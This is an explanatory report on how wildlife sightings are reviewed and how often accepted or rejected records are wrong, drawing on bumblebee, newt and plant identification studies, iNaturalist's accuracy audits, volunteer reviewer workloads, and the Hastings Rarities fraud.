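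A good reputation doesn't guarantee acceptance either. In January 2024, an experienced observer briefly saw what they took to be a Snowy Owl from a plane taxiing at Oakland airport. They told local birders quickly, but nobody could find it again. Although the species is very distinctive, most of the California committee didn't want to accept a record based on such a short view. California had only seven accepted Snowy Owls since 1975, all from two other counties, and the nearest known bird that winter was in Washington State. The observer may well have been right, but the decision seems reasonable given how rare the species is in California.

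Critics of the British national committee have also said that it should tell observers why it rejected their records. Keith Vinicombe, a British birder, complained in 2001 that the committee focused so much on small details that it couldn't "see the wood for the trees". The committee has responded to such criticism by publishing articles explaining some of its decisions, though these don't help observers whose records they don't cover.

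Other committees explain more. Missouri's committee publishes a brief reason for every refusal. California's annual reports usually give one too, and leave out the observer's name if the problem was the identification. The committee that keeps the British List explained in 2024 that it had found a report of a Trindade Petrel off Cornwall "not proven" because members couldn't reconcile conflicting descriptions of the bird's plumage and flight.

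## How often are accepted records wrong?

People who argue about the quality of wildlife records often quote error rates that measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that birdwatchers submit 10,000 records and 500 of them are wrong. A filter flags 600 records, half of them wrong. The reviewer accepts 30 of the 300 wrong ones by mistake and turns away 60 of the 300 right ones. That gives four rates:

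- **Error among submissions:** 500 of 10,000, or 5%.
- **Error among flagged records:** 300 of 600, or 50%.
- **Error among accepted records:** 230 of 9,670, or 2.4%. The reviewer let 30 of these through, and the filter never flagged the other 200.
- **Correct records turned away:** 60 of 9,500, or 0.6%.

A critic could quote the 50% and a supporter the 2.4% about the same platform. A scientist who downloads the data mostly needs the error rate among accepted records. The observers care more about correct records being rejected. For them, the 0.6% may be too reassuring, because the reviewer rejected 20% of the correct records they looked at.

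### What people submit

*Evaluating the ability of citizen scientists to identify bumblebee (Bombus) species* (Falk, Foster and colleagues, 2019) compared two British projects in which members of the public photographed bumblebees and tried to name the species. Experts then checked the photographs. They confirmed 59% of the names submitted to BeeWatch, which mostly attracted people with an interest in bumblebees, and 40% of those submitted to Blooms for Bees, which recruited gardeners.

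The researchers also measured accuracy across all the bees that the experts could identify. Photographers had named 49% of these correctly in BeeWatch and 44% in Blooms for Bees. The 59% may be slightly unfair to BeeWatch's volunteers, because it seems to include as failures any names given to photographs that were too poor for an expert to judge.

The two ways of counting can give very different results for a single species. Gardeners sent Blooms for Bees 474 reports of *Bombus hortorum*, the garden bumblebee, and only 23 were right. The experts found another 47 garden bumblebees that people had submitted under other names. So 5% of the reports were right, but people recognised 33% of the garden bumblebees they photographed. Perhaps people chose the name because they had seen the bee in a garden.

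Bumble Bee Watch is a similar project in North America. *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception* (MacPhail, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) compared 22,159 of its records with the experts' verdicts and found that 53% had the right name. The total appears to include 4,876 records that people submitted as a bumble bee of unknown species, which are not mistakes. Without them, 68% of the names were right.

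Users reported rare species too often. They reported the critically endangered rusty-patched bumble bee 762 times, but only 333 of those reports were right. They rarely missed a real one, since the experts found just 12 more under other names. For the common eastern bumble bee, the most common species in the data, 85% of reports were right, but users failed to recognise 40% of the real sightings. The unchecked records would therefore make the endangered species look more than twice as common as the experts found it to be, and the common one look scarcer than they found it.

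People seem to improve with practice. In BeeWatch, 31% of people's first records had the right name, compared with 55% of their tenth and later records. Some of that difference may be because less able people gave up early. Falk and colleagues also suspect that people guess more freely when they know an expert will check, which would mean that checking itself lowers the accuracy of submissions.

First identifications on iNaturalist can be just as unreliable. *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* analyzed more than 105,000 observations of paintbrushes, a group of wildflowers, and found that only about half of the first identifications matched the later Research Grade one. Review exists to catch these mistakes, so the figures for submissions do not measure how many errors remain afterwards.

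### iNaturalist's audits

iNaturalist has done more than any other large platform to find out. In 2017 it compared 1,156 experts' identifications with the names already on the observations. The experts agreed with 88% and contradicted 8%, according to iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017). That check did not separate Research Grade observations from the rest.

iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports the results of the first proper audit, which took place in January 2024. Staff drew 1,000 observations at random from the whole database and invited 1,232 users to check them. To qualify for a species or group, a user needed at least three "improving" identifications of it, meaning they were the first to suggest that name and other users later agreed. Of those invited, 887 (72%) took part. They checked 96% of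 the sample, with about four people looking at each observation.

The staff then compared these validators' identifications with the name each observation had when they drew the sample. If a validator gave the same name or a more precise one, the observation counted as correct. If a validator gave a conflicting name, or thought the evidence didn't justify a name as precise as the original, it counted as incorrect. An observation counted as uncertain if nobody suitable had checked it, if the validators could confirm only a broader group, or if they disagreed.

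The sample included 534 Research Grade observations, of which 95% were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect. iNaturalist had about 108 million Research Grade observations at the time, so a 2% error rate would mean more than two million incorrect records.

Only 13 observations made up that 2%. Eight had the wrong name, three had a name too precise for the evidence, and two combined photographs of different organisms. Of the 14 uncertain observations, three had no validator, and for seven the validators thought the name could be right but couldn't rule out others. Some of the 14 were presumably correct, so the true accuracy is probably between 95% and 98%, if the validators were right.

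iNaturalist repeated the audit three times that spring:

- In February it drew another 1,000 observations and chose validators with experience of the species on the same continent. iNaturalist put the accuracy of Research Grade observations at 97%. For those still waiting for enough agreement, it was 79%.
- In March it raised the sample to 10,000, with more than 2,750 validators, and the Research Grade figure was 95%.
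- In May it took another 10,000 and matched validators by country. The result was 95% again, as iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports.

The May round appears to be the latest that iNaturalist has published. The four rounds together cover 22,000 observations, 12,464 of them Research Grade. With a sample that large, sampling error could move the 95% average by only about half a percentage point, so any serious error must come from the method.

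### What the audits could miss

The validators could see everyone's earlier identifications. Several participants objected to this in January, and a staff member replied that hiding the identifications would matter only if iNaturalist wanted to measure the validators' skill as well as the observations' accuracy. This isn't very convincing, because the accuracy figure depends on the validators being right. If they had agreed with half of the wrong names they saw, the true share of incorrect observations would be about 4%, not 2%.

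One participant defended the method by pointing out that museum experts also see the old labels when they re-examine a specimen. That is true, but museums may simply have the same problem.

iNaturalist notes that validators disagreed with each other on only 1.6% of observations in January and 1.2% in February, though it accepts that the real rate could be higher because they could see each other's answers. It also argues that validators' mistakes could push the estimate down as easily as up. This seems right for random mistakes, but agreeing too readily with the existing name can only push it up. A participant suggested giving one group of validators the earlier identifications and hiding them from another group, which would settle the matter. iNaturalist doesn't appear to have tried it.

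The choice of validators is also somewhat circular, since they qualified by making identifications that other users agreed with. A participant in the March audit, commenting on loarie's post, described how this could go wrong. If a small group of users keeps giving a difficult bee a species name when the photographs justify only the genus, a search for validators with experience of that species may find mainly the people who made the mistake.

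The 95% average is also calculated across observations, so it depends heavily on common species and doesn't describe accuracy for a typical species. Half of the observations in the January sample belonged to species or groups with more than 16,000 observations each, such as mallards and monarch butterflies, which are hard to misidentify. Only 132 of the 1,000 belonged to species or groups with fewer than 1,000 observations.

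The samples for unusual groups are tiny. The January audit included six Research Grade observations of fungi, one of them incorrect. That gives an accuracy of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample) from 36% to 100%. After two audits there were only five Research Grade observations of rarer African insects. Three were correct, which gives a confidence interval of 15% to 95%. Even after all four audits, iNaturalist considered its samples of rare species too small for confident estimates and suggested deliberately sampling more of them. An office should probably do the same if its most important AI-written reports are also its least common.

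Some observations can't be audited from photographs. *A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations* covers 957 observations of marine species that are, or may be, outside their native range. The researchers couldn't score 37% of them, because the photographs were too poor or because telling the species apart requires molecular evidence.

### Checks by outside experts

*Quantifying error in occurrence data* (White, Soltis and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of iNaturalist's Research Grade plant observations from the southeastern United States with that of herbarium specimens, the pressed and dried plants that botanists keep in collections. The researchers expected the herbarium specimens to be more accurate. For each of ten plant families, they randomly selected 500 observations and 500 specimen images, then independently identified them using the standard guide to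 the region's plants.

| Verdict | iNaturalist, Research Grade | Herbarium images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84% | 76% |
| Incorrect | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Unsure | 14% | 15% |
| Outdated name | 0.6% | 3.9% |

iNaturalist did better, but the comparison is a little unfair to the herbaria. A specimen usually has just one image, while an iNaturalist observation often has several, and the researchers looked at the extra ones when the first wasn't enough. The botanist who originally named the specimen also had the plant itself. Many of the "unsure" verdicts were for sedges, which often require a close look at very small features.

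Of the iNaturalist observations that the researchers judged either correct or incorrect, only 1.6% were incorrect, so the 84% doesn't imply an error rate of 16%. The 1.6% is close to iNaturalist's own result. But the researchers' software showed each image's filename, which contained the existing species name, so this check wasn't blind either.

Mesaglio and colleagues (2025) organised a larger group of experts in Western Australia. Mesaglio describes the project in a forum post, *The value of expert identification blitzes*. Over three weeks, 52 taxonomists, botanists and other experts added identifications to almost 11,000 iNaturalist plant records. More than 7,000 of these already had a species name, and the experts agreed with 92% of them. They agreed with 97% of the roughly 3,500 that were Research Grade.

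According to Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia*, 83% of the wrong names were at least in the right genus. Error rates varied a lot between groups. Only 0.2% of 510 sundews had the wrong name, compared with 29% of plants in the genus *Geleznowia*. Botanists recognised only one species of *Geleznowia* until recently and now recognise seven, so records can become wrong without anyone having made a mistake at the time.

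The 97% may be too high for Western Australian plants in general, because it excludes records that the experts didn't review, including many of the hardest ones. Mesaglio names *Acacia* and two other genera with a large share of unreviewed records, which are difficult to identify from photographs and had few or no active specialists on the site. The researchers also treated an expert's identification as right unless a second expert corrected it.

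### How often are the experts wrong?

Nearly all of these figures use experts' answers as the standard, but experts make mistakes too, as Snapshot Serengeti's did. *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2018) tested 17 people licensed to survey for great crested newts, a protected species in the UK. Mistakes about this newt can be expensive, since protecting it from building work costs an estimated £20 million to £43 million a year in England. Applicants for the licence needed a reference from an existing licence holder but didn't have to pass an identification test.

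The researchers collected 80 photographs from the web, 20 each of the great crested, smooth, palmate and alpine newt. Each participant sorted the photographs into species and named the groups, with no time limit or discussion. On average, participants named 83% correctly, but individual scores ranged from 44% to 94%. The lowest scorer put 33 photographs in a "don't know" pile, which counted as wrong, so some of the spread reflects caution more than error.

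Accuracy varied widely by species. People recognised 96% of the great crested newts but only 69% of the palmate newts, and they misidentified nearly a quarter of the palmate newts as smooth newts.

All 17 people gave the same name to only 18 of the photographs, or 22.5%. Full agreement is unlikely in a group this large. If each person had an independent 83% chance of being right about every photograph, all 17 would be right about only 4% of them. They never all agreed on a wrong name. The 18 photographs were mostly easy, with 13 showing males in breeding condition, which have features such as crests and webbed feet.

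Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted the scores. People who rated themselves "very good" didn't do significantly better than those who chose "good". The only person who thought they were worse than their peers had the highest score when the researchers left out "don't know" answers and species that weren't in the test.

Austen and colleagues conclude that accuracy was independent of experience, but this seems too strong. The two had a moderate correlation of 0.43, and participants with at least 20 years' experience had the highest average accuracy, at 90%. With only 17 people, the study was too small to distinguish a real but modest benefit from chance. It does show that a few years of experience and a licence don't guarantee a good score.

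These results also call for caution because the "right" answers were the websites' labels, some of which could be wrong. The licence holders were also used to handling live newts, and the photographs came without a date or place.

*Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* (Colgan, Hatfield and colleagues, 2024) compared identifications from photographs with identifications from specimens, a better standard of comparison. Field workers with little training caught bumblebees in Montana and the Dakotas, took four to six photographs of each, and kept 561 of the bees as specimens. Experts identified the photographs and the specimens separately, without seeing the other result. They could identify 486 of the bees from both the photographs and the specimen, and the two identifications matched for 95% of those bees.

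The two names differed for 24 specimens, and the researchers sent 23 of these to another expert. The expert sided with the original specimen identification 11 times and with the photograph identification 10 times, and chose a third species in the other two cases. The researchers estimate that each method got about 2.5% of identifications wrong. They would have missed any bee that both methods misidentified in the same way.

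An expert error rate of 2.5% is close to the 2% of Research Grade observations that validators judged incorrect in iNaturalist's first audit. The validators could therefore have been wrong about some of those observations, and about some of the ones they judged correct. We can be fairly confident that the typical Research Grade observation is right, but we can't conclude much from the difference between 95% and 97%.

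### Correct records that get turned away

False rejections certainly happen, since records committees have accepted birds that they once refused, but it is much harder to find out how often.

The bumblebee projects give a rough idea of how often experts can't confirm a correct name for lack of evidence. Experts couldn't identify the bee in 20% of Blooms for Bees records and 11% of BeeWatch records, and Falk and colleagues think some of these had the right name. If people named these bees as accurately as the others, experts left about 22% of correct names unconfirmed in Blooms for Bees and 12% in BeeWatch. The real shares may be lower, because the bees that are hardest to confirm are often also the hardest to name.

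Colgan and colleagues measured this more directly. Experts identified 551 bees from specimens but couldn't name the species of 65 of them (12%) from the photographs. If somebody had submitted those photographs with the right name, a careful reviewer would have had to leave the record unconfirmed. Better photographs would have helped. In a subset the researchers examined more closely, the expert could identify 82 of 138 dry or slightly wet bees but only two of 30 wet and matted ones.

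Correct records can also get stuck without anyone doubting them. In Western Australia, about half of the plant records with a species name weren't Research Grade, and the experts agreed with 88% of these names. So nearly half of all the correctly named records hadn't reached the international database, mostly because they still needed a second person to agree. Scientists who use that database miss these records, just as if they had been rejected.

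### What nobody has measured

The table puts the main results under the rate that each one measures.

| Rate | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error among submissions | Blooms for Bees | 40% of names right |
| | BeeWatch | 59% of names right |
| | Bumble Bee Watch | 53% right, or 68% without "unknown species" |
| Error among flagged records | eBird, 2010 | 1.5% marked invalid |
| | eBird, 2013 and 2014 | about half marked invalid |
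| Error among accepted records | iNaturalist, January 2024 | 95% correct, 3% uncertain, 2% incorrect |
| | iNaturalist, February 2024 | 97% correct |
| | iNaturalist, March and May 2024 | 95% correct in each |
| | iNaturalist plants, southeastern US | 84% correct, 14% unsure, 1.3% incorrect |
| | iNaturalist plants, Western Australia | 97% correct |
| Correct records turned away | Bumblebees, Montana and the Dakotas | 12% identifiable from the specimen but not from photographs |
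| | eBird, iRecord and records committees | no published measurement |

All the figures for accepted records come from iNaturalist, where nearly every record has a photograph to check. No one appears to have published an estimate of how many accepted records are wrong across the whole eBird database. It also seems that no one has measured how many correct sightings eBird's reviewers, iRecord's verifiers or the committees reject. The committees' acceptance rates don't show how many of the sightings they rejected were correct.

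The fake sightings that Streby and colleagues submitted can't fill this gap, because none of them was true. A better test might be to take flagged records that have clear photographs, hide the photographs, and give the notes to reviewers who hadn't seen the records before. Researchers could then compare the reviewers' decisions with what the photographs show, which would measure both false acceptances and false rejections. The results might make the reviewers look too strict, because people probably write shorter notes when they have a photograph.

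Errors on eBird can affect research. Gorleri and Areta (2021) studied two species of *Elaenia*, a group of South American flycatchers that are hard to tell apart. According to the BOU, they found that misidentifications biased estimates of when each species is present.

Errors concentrated in one season can mislead scientists even if they are rare overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a migratory flycatcher has 1,000 correct records, all in summer, while observers record 10,000 sightings of a similar year-round species in winter. If they misidentify 1% of those winter birds as the migrant, less than 1% of the 11,000 records are wrong. But the migrant now has 100 winter records, all false, and a scientist could easily conclude that some of the migrants stay all year.

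Difficult species can have high error rates on iNaturalist too. *Community Science*, a 2026 study of small mammals, reports negligible error for distinctive species but about 20% for northern flying squirrels, which closely resemble southern ones. A researcher mapping the two squirrels would need to know about that 20% error rate, which iNaturalist's 95% average accuracy doesn't show.

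## Why do volunteers review, and what happens when the queue outgrows them?

Correct records, like those of the Western Australian plants, get stuck when nobody confirms them. Nearly all the people who could confirm records on iNaturalist, eBird and iRecord are volunteers, and they can stop whenever they like. The number of records that get checked therefore depends on whether volunteers enjoy the work or feel they ought to do it.

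### What do reviewers get out of it?

The best survey evidence comes from iNaturalist, which in December 2025 surveyed nearly 2,500 people who had each made at least 2,000 identifications. According to the summary in the WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026), the most popular reason for identifying was "To learn and become a better naturalist", which 1,522 people chose. Keeping the data accurate and giving something back to the community came next. When people rated their enjoyment from 0 to 10, the most common answer was 8.

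That result is encouraging, but the survey reached only people who had made at least 2,000 identifications, so it excludes anyone who tried identifying and gave up early.

*Participation Intensity Influences Motivations for Contributing to iNaturalist* (2025), a survey of 429 users, also found that learning was the top motive. Scientific motives grew with the number of observations a user had made, and egoistic motives held steady or grew too. This only partly matches earlier research, which had suggested that volunteers come to care more about science and conservation over time and less about personal benefit. The survey compared users by number of observations, so it is better evidence about observers than about reviewers.

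Reviewers' own accounts add detail, although they can't show how common a motive is. In the forum thread *Why do you identify on iNaturalist?*, one person wants to help others because they have been helped themselves, and also gives two "less noble" reasons. The first is that whatever they skip today doubles tomorrow's pile. The second is that so few others regularly identify the same things that it would hurt everyone if those people stopped.

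The evidence on why eBird's reviewers do the work is mostly anecdotal. Dan Burgin, who reviews records from three regions of New Zealand, took on the role in 2019 as part of a job coordinating a five-year national bird survey. Burgin talks mainly about how useful the data are for conservation. The team failed to get funding for the last two years of coordination and carried on unpaid. Local standing may also matter, since eBird shows a reviewer's region on their public profile and expects reviewers to be role models for other birders. Burgin doesn't mention this motive, but people may not like to admit to it.

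According to the Biological Records Centre's *What is verification?*, nearly all iRecord verifiers are experts working on behalf of national recording schemes. Duty to the scheme presumably motivates them partly, but this is a guess based on how the system works.

### What does a rejected record cost the observer?

eBird is very forgiving towards observers, because an unconfirmed record stays on their own list. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 299 species, and the doubtful Red-headed Woodpecker would be number 300. They can celebrate whatever the reviewer decides.

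Many people use eBird mainly to keep lists, as the Philadelphia reviewers writing for DVOC point out. They don't need to embellish their notes to keep a bird on their lists, which should prevent a lot of arguments. But the system doesn't discourage wishful thinking, because someone who wants a longer list has no reason to leave off a doubtful bird.

Some people also want other birders to see what they found, and they do lose something when a record is rejected. eBird asks users not to take review personally, which suggests that some do. Users can't contact a reviewer who hasn't written to them first. That probably spares reviewers some angry messages, but a user who wants to know what happened to a record has to ask eBird's staff.

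A records committee's verdict can affect an observer's reputation more than an eBird review can, and that reputation may count when the committee judges their next report. This gives observers a good reason not to submit sightings they are unsure of, but also more reason to make a description sound perfect or leave a genuine sighting unreported. I expect eBird to get more doubtful reports and fewer feuds than the committees, but nobody appears to have compared them.

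### Does iNaturalist reward quick agreement?

iNaturalist gives its identifiers a more visible reward, because it counts their identifications and ranks them on leaderboards. In 2017 a staff member explained in iNaturalist's discussion of its early accuracy tests that the counter simply counted everything. Clicking "Agree" on a mallard therefore earned as much as working out the name of an obscure beetle.

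Rosa, Cavallari and Salvador (2022), in *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs*, call people who exploit this "clickers". They checked 4,983 observations of Brazilian land snails and slugs and found that clickers hadn't often caused trouble. This is only partly reassuring, because few people trying to climb a leaderboard quickly would choose to identify these animals.

Complaints about thoughtless agreement are common, though. Warburton, Ascher and colleagues (2025) surveyed leading insect identifiers for *Community involvement in natural history*, and one named the Agree button as their biggest concern about Research Grade. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a user describes keeping a mental list of people who agree blindly. When someone on the list copies the user's identification, the user deletes the original so that the observation no longer appears to have two independent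 opinions. The user does this even though it lowers their place on the leaderboard.

Much of this agreement may have nothing to do with rankings. Another contributor to *Blog Post Discussion* says that most of their notifications come from observers who confirm an identification to say thanks. An observer with no idea what they photographed gets a name from an expert and clicks Agree, and the observation becomes Research Grade based on one informed opinion. The contributor suggests a higher grade that requires identifications from two people other than the observer, unless the observer has experience with that group of organisms. That would be safer, but many observations would need twice as much work from people who are already busy.

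The argument for rewarding confirmations is that iNaturalist needs them. Most of the unconfirmed names in Western Australia were right, so confirming them was worthwhile. A third matching identification also has some value, because the observation then keeps its status if one of the first two people deletes their account. But extra identifications make mistakes much harder to correct. It takes seven correct identifications to outvote three wrong ones, and eleven to outvote five.

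A user in the same forum discussion recalls that iNaturalist removed the Agree button from Research Grade observations in 2020 and restored it a couple of days later because the change was so unpopular. Some identifiers still choose not to agree on these observations, and iNaturalist acknowledges that they like to keep a reputation for not "piling on".

A daily limit would probably be worse. In *Lets talk about mega reviewers* (2017), a discussion of the most prolific identifiers, one user described a beetle specialist who could review 50 to 100 observations an hour and might well quit if limited to 50 a day. Another guessed that the people who identify the most are also the best at it. It might make more sense to rank people by their "improving" identifications, which iNaturalist already uses to choose validators for its audits, though even that could tempt people to guess early.

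eBird's reviewers face a different temptation. Accepting a doubtful record takes a moment, while questioning it means writing to someone who may be annoyed, and whom the reviewer may meet on their next outing.

### How far behind are the reviewers?

The Biological Records Centre's *iRecord News May 2024* (2024) reports that people added more than 4 million records in 2023 to iRecord and the apps and websites that share its database. That year 668 verifiers, 63 of them new, checked 2.5 million records, or about 3,700 each. At 30 seconds a record, the average for eBird's reviewers, that is about 31 hours a year, which seems manageable. But some verifiers must do far more, and iRecord would have needed about 400 more people working at the same rate to check all 4 million.

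Verifiers may eventually check most of the 1.5 million records a year that appear to go unchecked. Lowe, Pocock and Bowler, in *Supporting verification using new technologies*, found that 85% of iRecord's unverified records in August 2025 were less than a year old, and about half were less than a month old. If 1.5 million records from 2023 had still been waiting, they would all have been in the older 15%. The whole backlog would then have been at least 10 million records, with at least 8.5 million from the past year, more than twice the number that arrived in 2023. Either the verifiers caught up with most of the 2023 records later, or the two counts cover different sets of records. August is a busy time for recording insects, so a winter count might show an older queue.

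The wait depends heavily on the species. Ten groups made up more than half of the unverified records. Many fungus and lichen records had waited over ten years by the time someone checked them, which is partly good news because new verifiers had joined and worked through the old records. Some groups have no recording scheme. Others have a scheme that doesn't use iRecord, or one whose volunteers check records only once or twice a year.

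eBird has similar gaps. Some regions have just one or two reviewers, and it particularly wants more in the tropics. Even a well-documented record may take a week or two. Because the queue shows the newest records first, an old one can wait much longer, although it stays in the queue until somebody deals with it.

Reviewers on both platforms often start with the easier records. eBird says its reviewers may prioritize sightings with photographs and detailed notes. Most verifiers in Lowe and colleagues' two focus groups prioritized records that had photographs, came from experienced recorders, or were of common or distinctive species. This releases a lot of good data per hour of work, but the doubtful records wait longest. This order is almost the reverse of the hierarchy Baker and colleagues proposed, which reserves experts for difficult cases.

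iNaturalist's problem begins with a shortage of people identifying observations. Callaghan, Mesaglio and colleagues (2022) report in *The benefits of contributing to the citizen science platform iNaturalist as an identifier* that 92% of the platform's 2.5 million users in January 2022 only submitted observations. Warburton and colleagues counted more than 25 million insect observations that still lacked enough agreement at the end of 2024. The table compares their figures with eBird's.

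| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total eBird observations | 0.5 billion (2018) | 2 billion (2025) |
| eBird reviewers | over 1,300 (2018) | over 2,000 (2024) |
| Average identifications per iNaturalist insect identifier | 54 (2014) | 322 (2024) |
| Share of iNaturalist's insect observations at Research Grade | 69% (2011) | 58% (2024) |

A few insect identifiers do far more than the average. The top 500 have made 49 million identifications between them, and about half of those seem to come from the top 100. John Ascher, a bee specialist and one of the study's co-authors, has made 1.7 million. At ten seconds each, that would be more than two years of full-time work.

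Europe and North America have the highest share of insect observations at Research Grade. Only 13% of the site's 2,767 flea observations have reached that grade. But Warburton and colleagues cite earlier research in which the typical time to reach Research Grade, for all kinds of wildlife, fell from a year in 2011 to four hours in 2021. These times cover only the observations that reached the grade, so they can fall even while many others are still waiting.

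More identifiers would solve only part of this. Warburton and colleagues asked 50 of the top insect identifiers why so many observations never get a species name, and 34 replied, including four who later became co-authors. On average, they attributed 25% of the cases to a shortage of identifiers, 26% to features that photographs are unlikely ever to show, and 19% to poor photographs. These figures are opinions, but if roughly right, extra people could name the species in about 6 million of the 25 million observations. The rest mostly need better evidence or reference material.

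### Do reviewers burn out?

Some reviewers tire of the work, but it is hard to say how many. The verifiers in the iRecord focus groups generally found their workload manageable, though they felt growing pressure and worried that some schemes relied on very few people. The groups may have missed the most exhausted verifiers, since taking part meant giving up more time.

Volunteers who review records often have other roles in wildlife recording. *A Review of the Biological Recording Infrastructure in Scotland* (Wilson, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 290 people across the UK, most of them in Scotland. Of the 285 who listed their roles, 71 checked other people's records. Nearly two-thirds of the 285 had more than one role, such as collecting records or running a recording group.

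Review can depend heavily on one person. In Philadelphia, Doris McGovern reviewed the city's eBird records for more than a decade, "often thanklessly" in her successors' words, and it took four people to replace her. The only reason given in the announcement was that she was moving on to other pursuits, so it isn't clear whether she burned out.

On iNaturalist, one contributor to the survey discussion has cut identifying to a minimum, partly because observers can reach Research Grade just by agreeing with the first suggestion. Another says the volume of notifications drives identifiers away. Disputes also discourage identifiers. In *taxonomy strike*, users argue about one person having blocked another, and a commenter suggests that blocks shouldn't apply to identifications.

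There may also be fewer newcomers. A reader of the iNaturalist survey calculated in *Blog Post Discussion* that about 230 respondents had joined the site in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. The simplest explanation is that recent members haven't had time to make the 2,000 identifications the survey required. To tell whether the pool of reviewers is shrinking, we would also need to know how many leave each year, which the platforms don't seem to publish. iRecord's 63 new verifiers in 2023 could have been a net gain or barely enough to replace those who stopped.

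### What can a platform do, and what does it cost?

The quickest remedy is to accept records in bulk. iRecord added new tools for this in 2023, partly because of timed butterfly counts, in which someone records every butterfly they see in, say, 15 minutes. One count can produce dozens of records of the same species at the same place, and opening each one would waste a verifier's time.

Bulk acceptance is riskier when the records come from different people. Many verifiers in the focus groups had developed their own methods for approving batches of records that met certain criteria. Suppose a verifier approves 200 records this way, and 2% are wrong. At 30 seconds a record, they save 100 minutes and accept four incorrect records. That may be acceptable for common moths, but not for an invasive species. If each verifier has a private rule, a scientist also can't tell how closely anyone looked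 at a particular accepted record.

Automatic acceptance saves even more time and at least applies the same rule to everyone, although ordinary-looking mistakes still get through.

Sharing the work among more people seems better for quality. Butterfly Conservation recommends that its county recorders build teams, because assistants reduce the workload, provide company and can eventually take over. But an expert has to train them, which takes time away from reviewing. The Biological Records Centre's *BRC recording schemes meeting, 23 March 2019* (2019), the workshop report mentioned earlier, adds that new verifiers are useful only for species they can judge reliably. Verifiers at the meeting also wanted an easier way to see what their colleagues had decided. Without one, two people may check the same record or unknowingly make inconsistent decisions.

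Money could help with training, but it has tended to go elsewhere. The National Biodiversity Network's *Working Group data quality and verification terms of reference* (2016) describes concerns that funders had paid to attract novice recorders without a matching increase in support for the people who check their records. Each successful recruitment campaign then makes the queue longer. New Zealand's bird survey also lengthened eBird's queue, although Burgin's team tried to add reviewers to cope with the surge.

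Another option is to ask observers for better evidence. Identifiers surveyed by iNaturalist named poor photographs as their biggest difficulty, and an observer can take a second one from another angle in seconds. Verifiers at the 2019 workshop wanted iRecord to prompt people for evidence when a species needs it, but they worried about annoying regular recorders and putting off new ones. Prompting only for difficult species seems a reasonable compromise, though it can't help with a beetle that nobody can identify without a microscope.

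Finally, a platform can leave records unreviewed. This can be reasonable if everyone can see which records nobody has checked. iRecord stores unreviewed records safely, and local records centres can use them straight away with a warning attached. A verifier may check them later, as happened with the fungi. But observers find the wait disappointing, and Warburton and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that some iNaturalist users now also post their photographs on Facebook to get an answer.

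The bigger problem is that nobody knows which of the waiting records are urgent. On 31 July 2020 an iNaturalist user in Canada uploaded a photograph of a damaged elm leaf. Within eight hours Charley Eiseman, an expert on the traces insects leave on plants, suggested it could be the first North American record of the elm zigzag sawfly, an invasive pest from Asia. Government inspectors visited the site and collected specimens, and a search of other elm photographs on iNaturalist found more cases. Callaghan and colleagues point out that such a photograph is just one among millions until an expert sees it.

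## What happens when the claim or its evidence is machine-made or faked?

Most of the review described so far deals with honest mistakes. A reviewer checking whether a woodpecker was misidentified may not notice that someone has supplied false evidence, even when that evidence is a dead bird the reviewer can examine. The best-known example of such deception is over a century old.

### The Hastings Rarities

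Between 1892 and 1930, an unusually large number of rare birds were recorded around Hastings, on the south coast of England. In August 1962, the journal British Birds devoted an issue to these records and rejected 595 of them, 542 of dead birds and 53 of sightings. This removed 16 species and 13 subspecies from its list of British birds.

The likely motive was money. Rich collectors competed for rare birds killed in Britain, and a skin from Egypt or Siberia would not have counted. The journal's informants remembered specimens commonly selling for £5, though several collectors would pay up to £10 and the price sometimes reached £25. Most of the Hastings birds passed through the shop of George Bristow, a local taxidermist. Bristow said market gardeners and other people with guns brought them in, and recalled paying one supplier two shillings (a tenth of a pound) for a Red-throated Pipit. The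 journal suspected that somebody was importing dead birds, perhaps in ships' refrigerators, and passing them off as local.

Local ornithologists examined many of the birds "in the flesh", before the taxidermist stuffed them, and identified them correctly, but they couldn't establish where each bird had died. A refrigeration specialist told the journal that an ornithologist probably wouldn't have noticed the effects of chilling without already suspecting a trick and knowing what to look for. Only 70 of the 542 specimens came with any name for the person who shot or found them.

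The statistician Nelder, in *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities* (1962), looked at the records together instead. Nelder compared published reports of rare birds from 1895 to 1954 in the area within about 20 miles of Hastings Pier with those from the rest of Kent and Sussex, and counted birds of the same species found close together within a week as one occurrence. The rarest class consisted of birds with fewer than 20 accepted English examples in the standard handbook.

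| Area and period | Occurrences of rare birds | Share in the rarest class |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings, 1895–1924 | 516 | 47% |
| Hastings, 1925–1954 | 208 | 26% |
| Rest of Sussex, 1895–1924 | 76 | 20% |
| Rest of Sussex, 1925–1954 | 64 | 30% |
| Rest of Kent, 1895–1924 | 44 | 25% |
| Rest of Kent, 1925–1954 | 107 | 24% |

Nelder did not test whether 516 was too many, because the large total was the reason for investigating Hastings in the first place. The test was whether the mix of rarities differed, using the chi-squared statistic:

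χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Across the whole table, 36% of occurrences are in the rarest class, so Hastings in the early period should have had about 187 of them. It had 243, which adds about 17 to the statistic. Comparing early Hastings with everywhere else across all three rarity classes gives a total of 57.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 6 only one time in 20. The other five rows didn't differ significantly from each other.

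The early Hastings birds were odd in other ways too. In the rarest class, Hastings had 24 occurrences of three or more birds, compared with one in all the other rows combined, a party of Snow Finches in Kent that British Birds also struck out. The rest of Sussex and the rest of Kent never had more than three of the rarest birds in a year during the early period, while Hastings had 27 in its busiest year. British Birds also checked the Hastings birds against records from abroad. Pine Grosbeaks rarely leave northern Europe except in occasional mass movements, but none of the Hastings ones arrived in the three winters with the largest movements.

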